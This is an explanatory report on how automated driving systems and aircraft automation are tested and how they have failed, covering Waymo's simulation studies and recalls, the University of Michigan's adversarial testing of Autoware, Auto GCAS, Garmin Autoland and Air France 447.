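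In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues give numbers for a much smaller set, 72 of the 107 fatal crashes in Chandler from 2008 to 2017. They kept the crashes that they could reconstruct and that fitted Waymo's car and operating domain, then replaced the human drivers, one at a time, with Waymo's software.

In 52 simulations, the software replaced the person who had started the conflict, and it never made the same mistake. In another 39, it replaced the person who had to respond. Three of these were rear-end crashes in which it could do nothing about the vehicle behind. In 20 of the remaining 36, it slowed or adjusted early enough to prevent a collision without an emergency manoeuvre.

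That left 16 conflicts that required urgent braking or steering. Waymo's software avoided a collision in 12 of them (75 per cent) and NIEON in 10 (62.5 per cent). Compared with the original crashes, the software reduced the risk of serious injury by 93 per cent and NIEON reduced it by 84 per cent.

A difference of two collisions could easily disappear in another set of 16. The injury result is a little stronger, because the software did better in all six crashes that NIEON failed to avoid, mainly by responding sooner. In each, another road user turned left across the car's path, and in three NIEON had not started to brake or swerve before impact. But since NIEON itself achieved 84 per cent, most of the benefit in these conflicts probably came from approaching at a lawful speed and watching the road, which a careful person can also do.

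This comparison covers only the last few seconds before a potential crash. NIEON takes over from Waymo's software once a conflict has begun, at whatever speed and position the software has chosen. If the software approached a blind corner too fast, NIEON would start out too fast as well, and the test would not show the mistake. In one of the Chandler crashes, the real driver had been travelling just below the speed limit. NIEON started at Waymo's speed, which was at the limit, and ended up with a slightly higher injury risk than the real driver. The 20 crashes that the software prevented by acting early count equally for the software and NIEON, so the study does not show whether an attentive person would have anticipated them too.

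### A reference driver that can anticipate

In June 2026 Waymo announced a successor to NIEON called the Reference Driver (ReD). Waymo (2026) says that ReD can represent how a competent driver anticipates a risk and avoids the conflict, as well as which manoeuvre the driver picks. ReD also runs automatically, whereas with NIEON analysts have to mark the start and end of each surprising event by hand.

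*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026), by four Waymo researchers and three from Delft University of Technology, describes the underlying model. The simulated driver keeps predicting what the other vehicle might do, and at first expects it to obey the rules of the road. As events differ from this expectation, surprise builds up until it passes a threshold. The driver then compares a limited number of new plans and picks the one that best avoids a collision without needlessly harsh braking or leaving the lane. In one run, both cars were travelling at 15 m/s, 1.5 seconds apart, when the one in front braked hard. The simulated driver took 0.6 seconds to notice, another 0.6 to decide and 0.2 to move its foot to the brake.

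The researchers compared the model with data on people in three kinds of conflict. In one, staged in a driving simulator at the University of Leeds, an oncoming car swerved towards the participant. Most people steered round the car when it crossed at a sharp angle or came only partly into the lane, but most crashed when it headed straight for them. The model showed the same pattern, crashing in 82 per cent of the head-on runs. With ten times as many plans to choose from, it crashed in 52 per cent.

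That is a good result for a model of human behaviour but an awkward safety standard, because a self-driving car would match the model if it crashed in four out of five of these encounters. Testers who want a stricter standard may have to use a less human model, as Waymo did when it had NIEON choose the best of three manoeuvres. All three comparisons also start with a sudden action by another vehicle, so they provide little evidence about how well the model anticipates trouble. Waymo's announcement doesn't include scores for its own software against ReD.

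### The curse of rarity

Testers can simulate a whole district's traffic and let conflicts arise on their own instead of listing them. But dangerous events are so rare in ordinary driving data that it is hard to train or test a system on them, a problem researchers call the curse of rarity. Drivers in Michigan crash about three times per million miles, so a tester has to simulate about 33 million miles to see 100 crashes at that rate.

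In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the University of Michigan present a way to assess self-driving software without access to its inner workings. They first build simulated traffic that behaves like real traffic, then train the surrounding vehicles to make dangerous moves, such as cutting in, far more often than real drivers do. This produces many crashes quickly but makes the crash rate much too high, so they have to weight the results to correct for it.

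The correction uses importance sampling, a standard statistical method. It weights each simulated event by its probability in real traffic divided by its probability in the simulation.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dangerous cut-in happens in one of every 100,000 real encounters between cars, and the simulator raises this to one in ten. Each simulated cut-in then gets a weight of 1/10,000. If the tester runs 10,000 encounters, about 1,000 include a dangerous cut-in. If the software crashes in 50 of these, the weighted total is 50 × 1/10,000, or 0.005 crashes in 10,000 encounters, which equals one crash in two million. Without the adversarial drivers, the tester would need about two million encounters to see one crash of this kind.

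The estimated crash rate is only as accurate as the probabilities used to calculate it. If dangerous cut-ins were twice as common as assumed, the true crash rate would be twice the estimate. And if real drivers do something that the simulated ones never do, weighting cannot correct for the omission.

### The Michigan results

In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied the method to Autoware.Universe, open-source software that researchers use widely. It drove about 3,500 laps of a simulated Mcity, the university's test site, which has junctions and roundabouts. Its estimated crash rate was 3.01 per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the average Michigan driver's rate of 3.00 per million miles. The researchers told the software exactly where every other vehicle was, so failures to see other vehicles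 cannot explain the crashes.

The simulated traffic also exposed faults that no one had written a scenario to test. Autoware froze in a small roundabout when another vehicle edged in at a particular position, and its developers fixed the bug after the group reported it. Autoware also did not slow down for aggressive drivers when it had the right of way. At a junction where it had a green light, it stopped and blocked traffic because it predicted that a car facing a red light would run it.

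The second part of the assessment, which resembles a driving test, covers 14 basic skills because testing only extreme cases can miss incompetence in ordinary driving. Liu and colleagues cite research in which more than 90 per cent of self-driving car crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. They tested each skill in a set of cases from low to high risk, running each case three times. In the cut-in test, they set the difficulty using 11,701 recorded cut-ins. The high-risk cases needed harder braking than 99 per cent of the human drivers had used, but the researchers excluded any that needed harder braking than people had ever managed.

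A single collision meant failing the skill. Autoware passed six, including cut-ins, traffic lights and pedestrians at marked crossings, and failed eight:

| Skill that Autoware failed | Runs ending in a collision |
|---|---|
| Responding to a pedestrian crossing away from a marked crossing | 79% |
| Responding to an oncoming vehicle that enters its lane | 71% |
| Responding to a vehicle turning left | 56% |
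| Responding to a vehicle merging into a roundabout | 46% |
| Turning right | 32% |
| Merging into a roundabout | 7% |
| Responding to a vehicle turning right | 3% |
| Turning left across oncoming traffic | 3% |

These rates would be much lower in ordinary traffic, because the tests deliberately include many high-risk cases.

Liu and colleagues also tested a Tesla Model 3 with version 12.5.5 of the company's Full Self-Driving software on the real track. The car faced a robotic dummy car turning left in five cases and a child dummy crossing away from a marked crossing in another five, all at about 20 mph. It passed all ten. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because software that failed a quarter of such cases would still have about a 6 per cent chance of passing ten in a row. They meant the trial to show that their method works on a commercial car, not to rate the Tesla.

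Autoware's results are weak evidence about commercial robotaxis, and Liu and colleagues note that it may not perform as well as Waymo's software. A more important concern is that the method might not give a fair result for a system close to human ability. The simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, almost exactly the real rate, and had a similar mix of crash types. But the researchers had no real data to check the simulated speeds and traffic density against, and they say that reproducing human driving realistically over long periods is still a significant challenge. An error of a factor of two in the simulated traffic would hardly matter for software that is 1,000 times worse than people, but it could reverse the result for software about as safe as people.

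The 14 skills match the types of collision that make up 63 per cent of reported crashes in the surrounding county. Autoware was tested on them in simulated daylight and dry weather, on roads with a 30 mph limit. None of the skills requires a car to follow a police officer's hand signals or navigate road works.

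## Driverless cars in road works, power cuts and police stops

Waymo's cars have had trouble with road works, police directing traffic and traffic lights that have gone out, even though they crash far less often than the average driver on city streets. Few of these incidents hurt anyone, but they show how a learned system copes when the rules of a road change temporarily. Human drivers deal with such changes by reading cones, gestures and each other's behaviour.

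### Closed freeway lanes

The 2026 freeway incidents started in Phoenix, where Waymo's cars drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones in one event on 11 April and five on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its operation handled closures. On 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered active road works. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

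In June Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles, all those able to drive on freeways without a driver. Waymo says in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the cars could enter a construction zone at speed because they failed to recognise it, because they gave too much priority to avoiding some other hazard, or both. A car with the second fault may recognise the zone and still treat it as the lesser danger. The report does not give the number of entries each fault caused.

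A competent driver who sees a line of cones slows down, merges early and stays out of the closed lane even if it looks empty, because there may be workers on foot further along. The gap between two cones is often wide enough for a car, but people see the whole row as a barrier. They also notice the cars ahead moving over.

Waymo's update made the software better at recognising construction zones, ranked them above other freeway hazards and slowed the car when it might be inside one. Waymo also improved its advance information about planned closures and gave remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered one. Waymo began resuming freeway trips on 25 June.

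The problem came back in the autumn. The next recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). On 5 November, three cars entered an active closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco.

The following day, on Interstate 280, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were running a traffic break, a rolling roadblock that holds back the vehicles behind it. In *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Potter describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down. The car also drove briefly on the shoulder.

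Most drivers can understand a traffic break without having seen one. They see a police car holding back several lanes and nobody passing it, and infer that they shouldn't pass either. The software here may have treated the patrol car as an ordinary slow vehicle and so looked for a way round it.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo's passenger service and driverless testing from the state's freeways on 11 November, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). A DMV spokesman quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* called the cars' freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering areas where people were working. He added that the latest incidents happened after the restrictions and corrective actions that followed 18 May.

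When the order became public on 17 November, Waymo paused driverless freeway trips nationwide, including in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California's order does not apply. It still tests on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel. The DMV has given no date for lifting the restriction and first wants proof that the system can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

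Waymo says the closed-lane events caused no collisions or injuries, and described them as "largely isolated incidents". On 19 November it filed another recall, covering 4,488 vehicles, because a car may enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in what Waymo calls unusual circumstances. At the end of November its only remedy was to keep the cars off freeways while it worked on a fix.

The counts are similar, with 13 entries in 38 days in the spring and 11 incidents in 40 days in the autumn. The June update may still have helped, because Waymo's cars may have driven more freeway miles and encountered more closures in the autumn.

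People drive into work zones too. Federal crash records show about 900 deaths in US work zones in 2023, nearly all in crashes that involved only human drivers. That figure covers all crashes, including rear-end collisions in queues, so it does not show how often drivers enter a closed lane. The deaths are also spread over more than three trillion miles of driving, or more than three billion miles per death. Waymo's cars have driven only a small fraction of that distance. A fleet that handled closures much worse than people do could easily have driven that far without killing anyone, so a clean injury record is weak evidence of its skill in work zones.

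### Police directing traffic

Waymo filed a second recall on 19 November, for junctions where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. The recall followed a collision described in Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). A Waymo was following an officer's directions when something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the fault as failing to stay stopped for hand signals. The car probably moved off once it could no longer see the officer.

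A driver would remember that an officer had been standing there a few seconds earlier and would wait. The mistake resembles one in the 2018 Uber crash, when the software kept discarding its record of the pedestrian's path. Waymo had updated its whole fleet by 6 November, two weeks before it announced the recall.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, nearly a third of San Francisco lost power and traffic lights went dark across the city. Mijares Torres (2025) reported in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* that videos on social media showed several Waymos stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

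Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where everyone stops and then goes in turn. Human drivers in California are supposed to do the same. Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

But the cars sometimes asked remote staff to confirm a decision before they moved. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its service, and says they had worked in smaller outages. In this larger outage, requests rose sharply and a backlog built up. Some cars waited for an answer, which added to the congestion.

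A queue like this can grow quickly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that remote staff can answer ten requests a minute and normally receive three. If an outage raises this to 15, the queue grows by five a minute, and after 20 minutes 100 requests are waiting. The next car to send a request will wait ten minutes for an answer. A test of one car at one junction with its traffic lights out would not reveal this delay, because the car would receive an answer within seconds.

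Human drivers at a dark junction watch each other and edge forward when it seems to be their turn. After two or three such junctions in a row, they realise that the power is out. Waymo's main fix gives its cars some of this context by sending them information about regional outages, so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. The company also said it would revise its emergency procedures and update its training for first responders.

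Waymo attributes the gridlock mainly to the size of the outage and the number of dead signals. This is plausible, since police had to direct traffic at some junctions. After city officials urged people to stay off the streets, Waymo paused its service, had its cars pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in waves.

Some of the stopped cars also blocked each other. According to a commentary from the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School, staff might have needed to free certain robotaxis before others could move. That is difficult if remote assistance handles each car separately.

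### Stopped school buses and flooded roads

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, and wait until the bus driver switches off the lights and folds the arm away. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars sometimes slowed or stopped, then drove on while the lights were still flashing.

Waymo explains the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). It had designed its cars not to get in the way of buses and other priority vehicles. That feature had caused no such trouble until a software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. The software could then treat a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus and needing to move. A competent driver understands that the bus has stopped because children are getting on or off, and that the car should wait.

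NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a Waymo drove past a school bus's extended stop arm. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week by then, and NHTSA judged it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened. Waymo sent a fix to all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall in December. The company knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

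Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers at this task. But Austin's school district reported five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. The district asked the company to stop driving near schools when pupils were arriving or leaving. In January 2026, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal body that investigates major accidents, began looking into further incidents in Austin.

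In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Schools in Austin have documented 19 violations, and schools in Atlanta have documented six. In one of the Austin cases, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. According to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026), Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March 2026, so later changes may have helped.

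Human drivers also pass stopped school buses illegally, and Waymo's safety board looked at how often they do so before deciding on the recall. The company may be right that its cars now do better than people, but violation counts can't show whether it is without the number of stopped buses the cars encountered.

Floods exposed a different weakness. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and drove into it. Better sensors would not have helped, because the car had already recognised the hazard. A careful driver who couldn't tell how deep the water was would stop and find another route.

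Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. Its interim remedy, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), was to keep the cars away from faster roads at times and in places with a high risk of flooding. Like the freeway pause, this reduces failures by limiting where and when the cars drive, but does not make them better at handling the conditions they avoid.

### When stopping does harm

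A self-driving car's usual fallback is to stop. Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Stopping Fails* that this works only if other road users can adapt to a stopped vehicle. They collected public reports of incidents in which stopping caused trouble.

In Austin in 2026, a driverless car stopped in the road near a fatal shooting and blocked an ambulance until first responders steered it out of the way. Three people died in the shooting and 14 went to hospital, but Tandon and colleagues do not say whether the delay harmed any of them. During severe weather in the same city in 2024, several driverless cars pulled over as a precaution and partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp.

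A fallback can also injure someone directly. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her about six metres as it tried to pull over. A person at the wheel would probably have got out to look before moving the car.

These reports come largely from city officials and news outlets, and they include no count of the stops that prevented a crash. They are good evidence that stopping can do harm, but they can't show how often it does.

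A car that stops in a moving freeway lane may be hit from behind. One that has already entered a freeway construction zone must either stop among workers and machinery or drive on past them. At 65 mph a car travels about 290 metres in ten seconds, so a remote assistant who needs that long to understand the scene will often be too late to keep the car out of the zone.

Tandon and colleagues want cars that understand gestures and spoken instructions, and more guidance from people when a car is stuck. The power cut showed a limit to relying on human guidance, because the people became the bottleneck. Waymo has reduced the need for remote checks at traffic lights without power, while giving its staff more scope to help in freeway work zones. That seems reasonable, because a city-wide outage produces requests from hundreds of places at once, while a confusing lane closure usually involves only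 a few cars.

### One fault in many cars

Every car in a driverless fleet can share the same fault, which engineers call a common-cause failure, whereas human drivers mostly make mistakes independently. On the form that manufacturers submit to NHTSA, Waymo reported that 100 per cent of the recalled vehicles had the defect in each of its school bus, flood and June construction-zone recalls.

Suppose that seven cars approach the same lane closure and each has a hypothetical 1 per cent chance of driving into it. If the cars have human drivers who err independently, the chance that all seven go in is 0.01 to the seventh power, or one in 100 trillion. If the cars run the same software and face much the same scene, that chance could be close to 1 per cent. The average number of cars entering is 0.07 in both cases, so an average failure rate would not reveal the difference. Real drivers' errors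 are not fully independent, because a badly placed sign can confuse many of them and people tend to follow the car in front, but drivers are much less alike than copies of a program.

Shared faults can also stop many cars at once. In 2023, around ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in San Francisco's North Beach, clustered in the travel lanes of narrow streets. In the 2025 power cut, the cars' software kept working, but they all depended on the same remote staff.

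Companies try to limit this risk by releasing software to a few vehicles first, which works well for faults that show up quickly. The release that caused the school bus problem was dated 20 August 2025 and went to most of the fleet in mid-September. The first event that Waymo later traced to it happened on 22 September, when nearly every car already had the faulty software.

Shared software also lets a company correct faults quickly. Waymo updated more than 3,000 cars in 12 days to correct the school bus fault, and nobody could retrain 3,000 human drivers that quickly. But the later school bus violations and the return of the freeway incidents suggest that an update can fix the cases engineers have seen without fixing similar ones.

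### Why injury statistics barely register these events

Waymo's published comparison with human drivers excludes freeways, so it would have left out the closed-lane events even if they had ended in serious crashes.

Counting all 24 construction-zone and closed-lane events from 2026 as injury crashes would hardly change Waymo's result. Its injury crash rate would rise from 0.67 to about 0.76 per million miles, which would still be 80 per cent below the human benchmark, compared with 82 per cent now.

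If a patient dies after a stopped robotaxi delays their ambulance, crash statistics do not include the death. They also exclude such deaths when a human driver blocks the ambulance, so it is unknown how much robotaxis and human drivers differ in this respect.

Waymo's cars crossed 7,000 dark traffic signals during the power cut. That count is a first step towards measuring how reliably they handle such outages. But Waymo did not publish how many cars got stuck at a dark signal or for how long, and nobody counted the human drivers who went through without stopping.

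## Aircraft automation when the pilot cannot cope

A driverless car in trouble can usually stop and wait for remote staff, but an aircraft has to keep flying until somebody or something lands it. Aviation has therefore had to work out how to transfer control between person and machine during an emergency. Some aircraft systems take over from a pilot who has passed out or lost track of the ground. Others switch off when their data become unreliable, leaving the pilot a few seconds to find out why. All the systems described here that are in regular service use conventional automation.

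### How Auto GCAS keeps fighter jets off the ground

In a hard turn, a fighter pilot can weigh more than eight times as much as usual. The force drains blood from the brain and can knock the pilot out within seconds. Other pilots stay awake but lose their sense of which way is up, or concentrate so hard on a target that they fly into the ground. According to Air Force statistics in Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, crashes in which a working aircraft hits the ground account for 26 per cent of F-16 losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths.

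Lockheed Martin, the Air Force Research Laboratory and NASA developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) to prevent these crashes. The jet carries a digital map of terrain heights and tracks its own position and speed. The software continually calculates the path the jet would follow if it started a recovery now, rolling upright and then climbing at 5 g (five times the force of gravity). The software does nothing while that path clears the ground. Thuloweit explains in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* that the autopilot starts the recovery at the instant the predicted path touches the terrain. The pilot gets control back once the jet is climbing safely.

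A simplified calculation shows how late this is. Suppose a jet is diving towards flat ground at 45 degrees and 250 m/s (900 km/h), so that it loses about 177 metres of height every second. Rolling upright takes, say, one second and costs 177 metres. If the speed *v* stays constant, the height lost in a pull of *n* times gravity from a dive angle *γ* is

height lost = (*v*²/*g*) × ln[(*n* − cos *γ*) / (*n* − 1)]

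For a 5 g pull this comes to about 450 metres. The whole recovery needs roughly 630 metres, so the software would act about 3.5 seconds before impact.

A device that only sounded a warning would have to act much earlier to give the pilot time to respond. In Landman and colleagues' stall experiment, surprised airline pilots took 4.1 seconds on average to make their first response. Allowing for that delay would raise the trigger height in this example to about 1,350 metres, where a pilot attacking a ground target may still be diving on purpose. Few pilots who intend to pull out would wait until 630 metres, so an activation at that height is seldom a false alarm. But a late recovery leaves little margin if the map or the jet's position is wrong.

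The developers ranked the system's requirements, which Shapiro lists in *Point of Recovery*:

1. Do no harm. The system must not make the jet lose control, exceed what the aircraft or the pilot can stand, or create a new danger.
2. Do not interfere. Pilots must be able to fly low, use weapons, dogfight and hold close formation without the system stepping in.
3. Prevent collisions with the ground.

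The system's purpose can reasonably come last because a pilot whom Auto GCAS fails to save is no worse off than one in a jet without it, while an unnecessary pull-up in close formation could kill two people who were in no danger. Pilots can also override the system, and they would probably do so often if it kept interrupting them.

### The trainee who passed out

On 5 May 2016, a trainee F-16 pilot from an allied air force was practising air combat over the south-western United States with his instructor, Major Luke O'Sullivan, who was flying another F-16. The trainee, call sign Ocho, started a turn of more than 8 g and blacked out. His vision usually narrowed gradually under high g, but he told Thuloweit that this time he had no warning.

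The trainee's jet fell from an altitude of more than three miles to below 4,400 feet while O'Sullivan called "recover" over the radio. O'Sullivan thought the trainee could not wake in time, and by Shapiro's account the trainee was less than four seconds from death. Auto GCAS rolled the jet upright and put it into a climb. The trainee regained consciousness during the recovery, saw the ground approaching fast and pulled back on the stick as well. O'Sullivan learned only from the cockpit recording after the flight whether the trainee or the software had saved the jet.

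In this case, the automation was compared with an unconscious pilot, who could not fly the aircraft, so outperforming him is little evidence of flying skill. But losing consciousness does kill fighter pilots, and training cannot completely prevent it.

Auto GCAS has also rescued pilots who were awake. In June 2020, an F-22 pilot in cloud over Alaska was looking at a display when his jet rolled past vertical and began to dive. The software took over at about 600 mph, and the jet levelled out about 2,600 feet above the ground, according to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*.

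### Counting saves and misses

According to the latest count, the ground collision avoidance system has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that Tal Galaor, who runs Lockheed Martin's Israeli business, gave these figures when she announced that Israel's F-16s would get the system. An older page on Lockheed's website has the same totals, so the count may be out of date.

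F-22s add either one or three more saves, depending on whose count is used. In one disputed case in 2016, the software only alerted the pilot, who had not noticed that he was descending towards the sea, and he pulled up himself. The Air Force Safety Center counts this as a save because he would probably have kept descending without the alert, but Lockheed does not. The F-22 has a simpler version of the system, which uses a minimum altitude set by the pilot instead of a terrain map, and it records less of the data that Lockheed uses to check a save.

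These counts are impressive compared with the Air Force's 2016 forecast that Auto GCAS would save 10 lives and more than 14 aircraft over the F-16's remaining service life. The system has already saved more than 10 lives, but not more than 14 aircraft.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* makes the boldest claim, that the system can prevent 98 per cent of F-16 ground collisions. If that is right, fitting it to every jet would prevent nearly three quarters of all F-16 deaths, since these collisions cause 75 per cent of them. The laboratory does not explain how it arrived at the 98 per cent figure. Its testers recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries in 103 flights without a failure, which by the rule of three suggests a failure rate below about 0.2 per cent in similar conditions. But the test jets had working sensors and power supplies, and a real emergency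 may begin with the loss of one or both.

In May 2023, an F-16 in South Korea had just entered cloud after take-off when it lost part of its electrical power. In less than 30 seconds, Air & Space Forces Magazine reports, the failures included the navigation system and Auto GCAS, the system that protects disoriented pilots. The same fault also misled the pilot. His instruments showed a false horizon with no sign that anything was wrong, according to the U.S. Air Force accident report. He became disoriented, descended until he was too low to recover, and ejected safely at 710 feet.

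This is the clearest public example of a miss. One miss and 12 saved F-16s would give a success rate of 92 per cent, but with so few events the true rate could still be 98 per cent. A better estimate would need a full list of crashes and near-crashes of jets fitted with Auto GCAS, whether or not the system worked, and the Air Force does not publish one alongside its list of saves.

Poor statistics had already delayed Auto GCAS by years. The system worked by the early 1990s, but the Air Force halted the programme because of a study of crashes involving disoriented pilots. In 2003 Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, went back to that study and found that it lacked the flying hours needed to calculate a crash rate, so he collected them himself. He found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft happened because the pilot was incapacitated or reacted too slowly to avoid the ground,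 rather than because of combat or mechanical failure. His review helped to revive the programme, and the system entered service in F-16s in 2014. Aviation Week reported in September 2026 that the US Navy plans to fit it to the Super Hornet and the Growler.

### Autoland's first emergency

Auto GCAS controls a jet for a few seconds and then returns control to the pilot, but Emergency Autoland, which Garmin makes for small private and business aircraft, has to fly the rest of the way and land. Its inspiration was a 1999 crash that killed the golfer Payne Stewart and five others. Their Learjet lost cabin pressure, the pilots passed out, and the aircraft flew on for nearly four hours before crashing in South Dakota.

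A passenger or pilot can start Garmin's Autoland with one button, and it can also start by itself, for example after a loss of cabin pressure. It first holds the aircraft level or climbs away from high ground. An algorithm then picks an airport based on factors such as runway size, wind and rain. Autoland flies there, uses a synthetic voice to tell air traffic control what is happening, lands, brakes to a stop and shuts down the engines. Garmin began test flights in 2014, made its first fully automatic landing nearly two years later, and received certification in 2020.

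Garmin's Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025. A Beechcraft King Air B200 with two pilots and no passengers had left Aspen, Colorado, and was climbing through 23,000 feet when it suddenly lost cabin pressure. The pilots put on their oxygen masks. Garmin's emergency descent system and Autoland engaged automatically, selected Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver and landed the aircraft there without injuries.

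The pilots were conscious throughout and could have switched Autoland off. According to a statement from their employer, Buffalo River Aviation, quoted in King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation*, they left it on because they were in cloud over mountains, ice was forming on the aircraft, and they did not know why the cabin had lost pressure. They also could not keep some of Autoland's functions and fly the rest by hand, because the system can only be used in full. They decided to monitor it and be ready to take over.

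People listening on the ground, however, heard a synthetic voice announce "pilot incapacitation" and give the time to landing. Autoland could not check whether anyone was fit to fly, and its designers had assumed that nobody would be. One of the pilots did reach controllers, and CBS News quotes him as telling them, "We lost pressurization." But The Air Current, an aviation news service, reports that the crew said they could talk only on the emergency frequency, and that another voice on the radio added that they would have to cancel Autoland to change frequency. AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes* reports that the local fire department was puzzled to find two men who needed no treatment.

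### Should a conscious crew use it?

Some pilots praised the crew for accepting help in a bad situation, while others criticised them for letting a machine do their job. The stronger criticism concerns how Garmin and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) justified the system. Airliners that land automatically in fog carry two or three copies of important equipment and use airports with approved guidance systems. Garmin argued that requiring this would make Autoland impractical for small aircraft, and that a lower standard was acceptable because people aboard an aircraft with no pilot able to fly it had little chance of surviving anyway. The FAA and its European counterpart largely agreed. Neither the FAA nor Garmin will say which requirements they relaxed.

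That argument depends on who would otherwise fly the aircraft. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Autoland lands safely in 95 of 100 emergencies. If the only pilot is unconscious, nearly all of those 95 flights would otherwise have crashed. But if a healthy crew would have landed 99 of the 100 safely, using Autoland instead raises the number of crashes from one to five.

A healthy crew's chances are lower in icy cloud over mountains than on a clear day, so this crew may have chosen correctly, but they had little information to base the choice on. Autoland is not programmed to go around, which means breaking off a landing and trying again. Pilots do this routinely, for instance when another aircraft is on the runway. The King Air's flight manual supplement does not mention that Autoland lacks this ability, and The Air Current could not establish whether any operator formally trains pilots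 to supervise Autoland.

The rules on when pilots may use Autoland are also not entirely clear. The same supplement restricts it to emergencies "resulting from pilot incapacitation". The FAA told The Air Current that partly incapacitated pilots may use it and that pilots must not use it outside an emergency, but this does not settle whether a healthy crew may use it in a serious emergency. Buffalo River relied on a general rule that lets the pilot in command depart from any other rule as far as an emergency requires.

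If the landing had gone wrong, the pilots would almost certainly have taken the blame, even if they lacked the information to supervise the system properly. Anna Dietrich, an aviation policy consultant, told The Air Current that automating a whole function is generally safer than automating part of it, because there are fewer chances for miscommunication between the person and the machine. Garmin avoided most of this miscommunication by assuming that no pilot would be involved. A fit pilot who stays at the controls is legally responsible for the system but has few ways to intervene other than switching it off.

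Reliable Robotics, which is developing an autopilot for every phase of a normal flight, has taken the harder approach. It aims to fully meet the existing standards for automatic landing, and it keeps a trained pilot responsible, at first in the cockpit and later on the ground. The company puts much of its effort into showing the pilot what the aircraft is doing and letting them change it.

Garmin and the FAA said they would study the Colorado flight, and the FAA opened an investigation. By early December 2026, neither the FAA nor the NTSB appeared to have published findings. Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, counted the flight as the only recorded activation in a real emergency up to mid-October. One success in one attempt is very weak evidence, since a system that worked only half the time would have a 50% chance of succeeding on its first attempt.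 Most of the case for Autoland still rests on Garmin's tests and its analysis of possible failures.

### Air France 447

Control passed from the autopilot to the pilots before an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. France's accident investigators, the Bureau d'Enquêtes et d'Analyses (BEA), reconstructed the flight from its recorders and published their final report in 2012.

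The aircraft was cruising on autopilot at 35,000 feet at night. The captain had gone to rest and left two co-pilots in the cockpit. Ice crystals then blocked the pitot probes, small tubes that measure airspeed from the pressure of the oncoming air. The speed readings became inconsistent, so the autopilot disconnected, and soon the automatic control of engine power did too. The flight controls also switched to a simpler mode, without the protection that normally stops a pilot from stalling an Airbus.

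An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose much of their lift. Pilots recover by lowering the nose, but the co-pilot at the controls pulled it up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet while losing speed. Less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected, a stall warning began and sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it.

The captain came back about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. By then the aircraft was falling at around 10,000 feet a minute with its nose still raised. It hit the water less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection.

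The failure was minor at first. The engines and control surfaces worked, and the aircraft would have kept flying if the pilots had held its attitude and engine power roughly where they were. The false speed readings lasted about a minute at most. The BEA concluded that the crew never understood that the aircraft had stalled.

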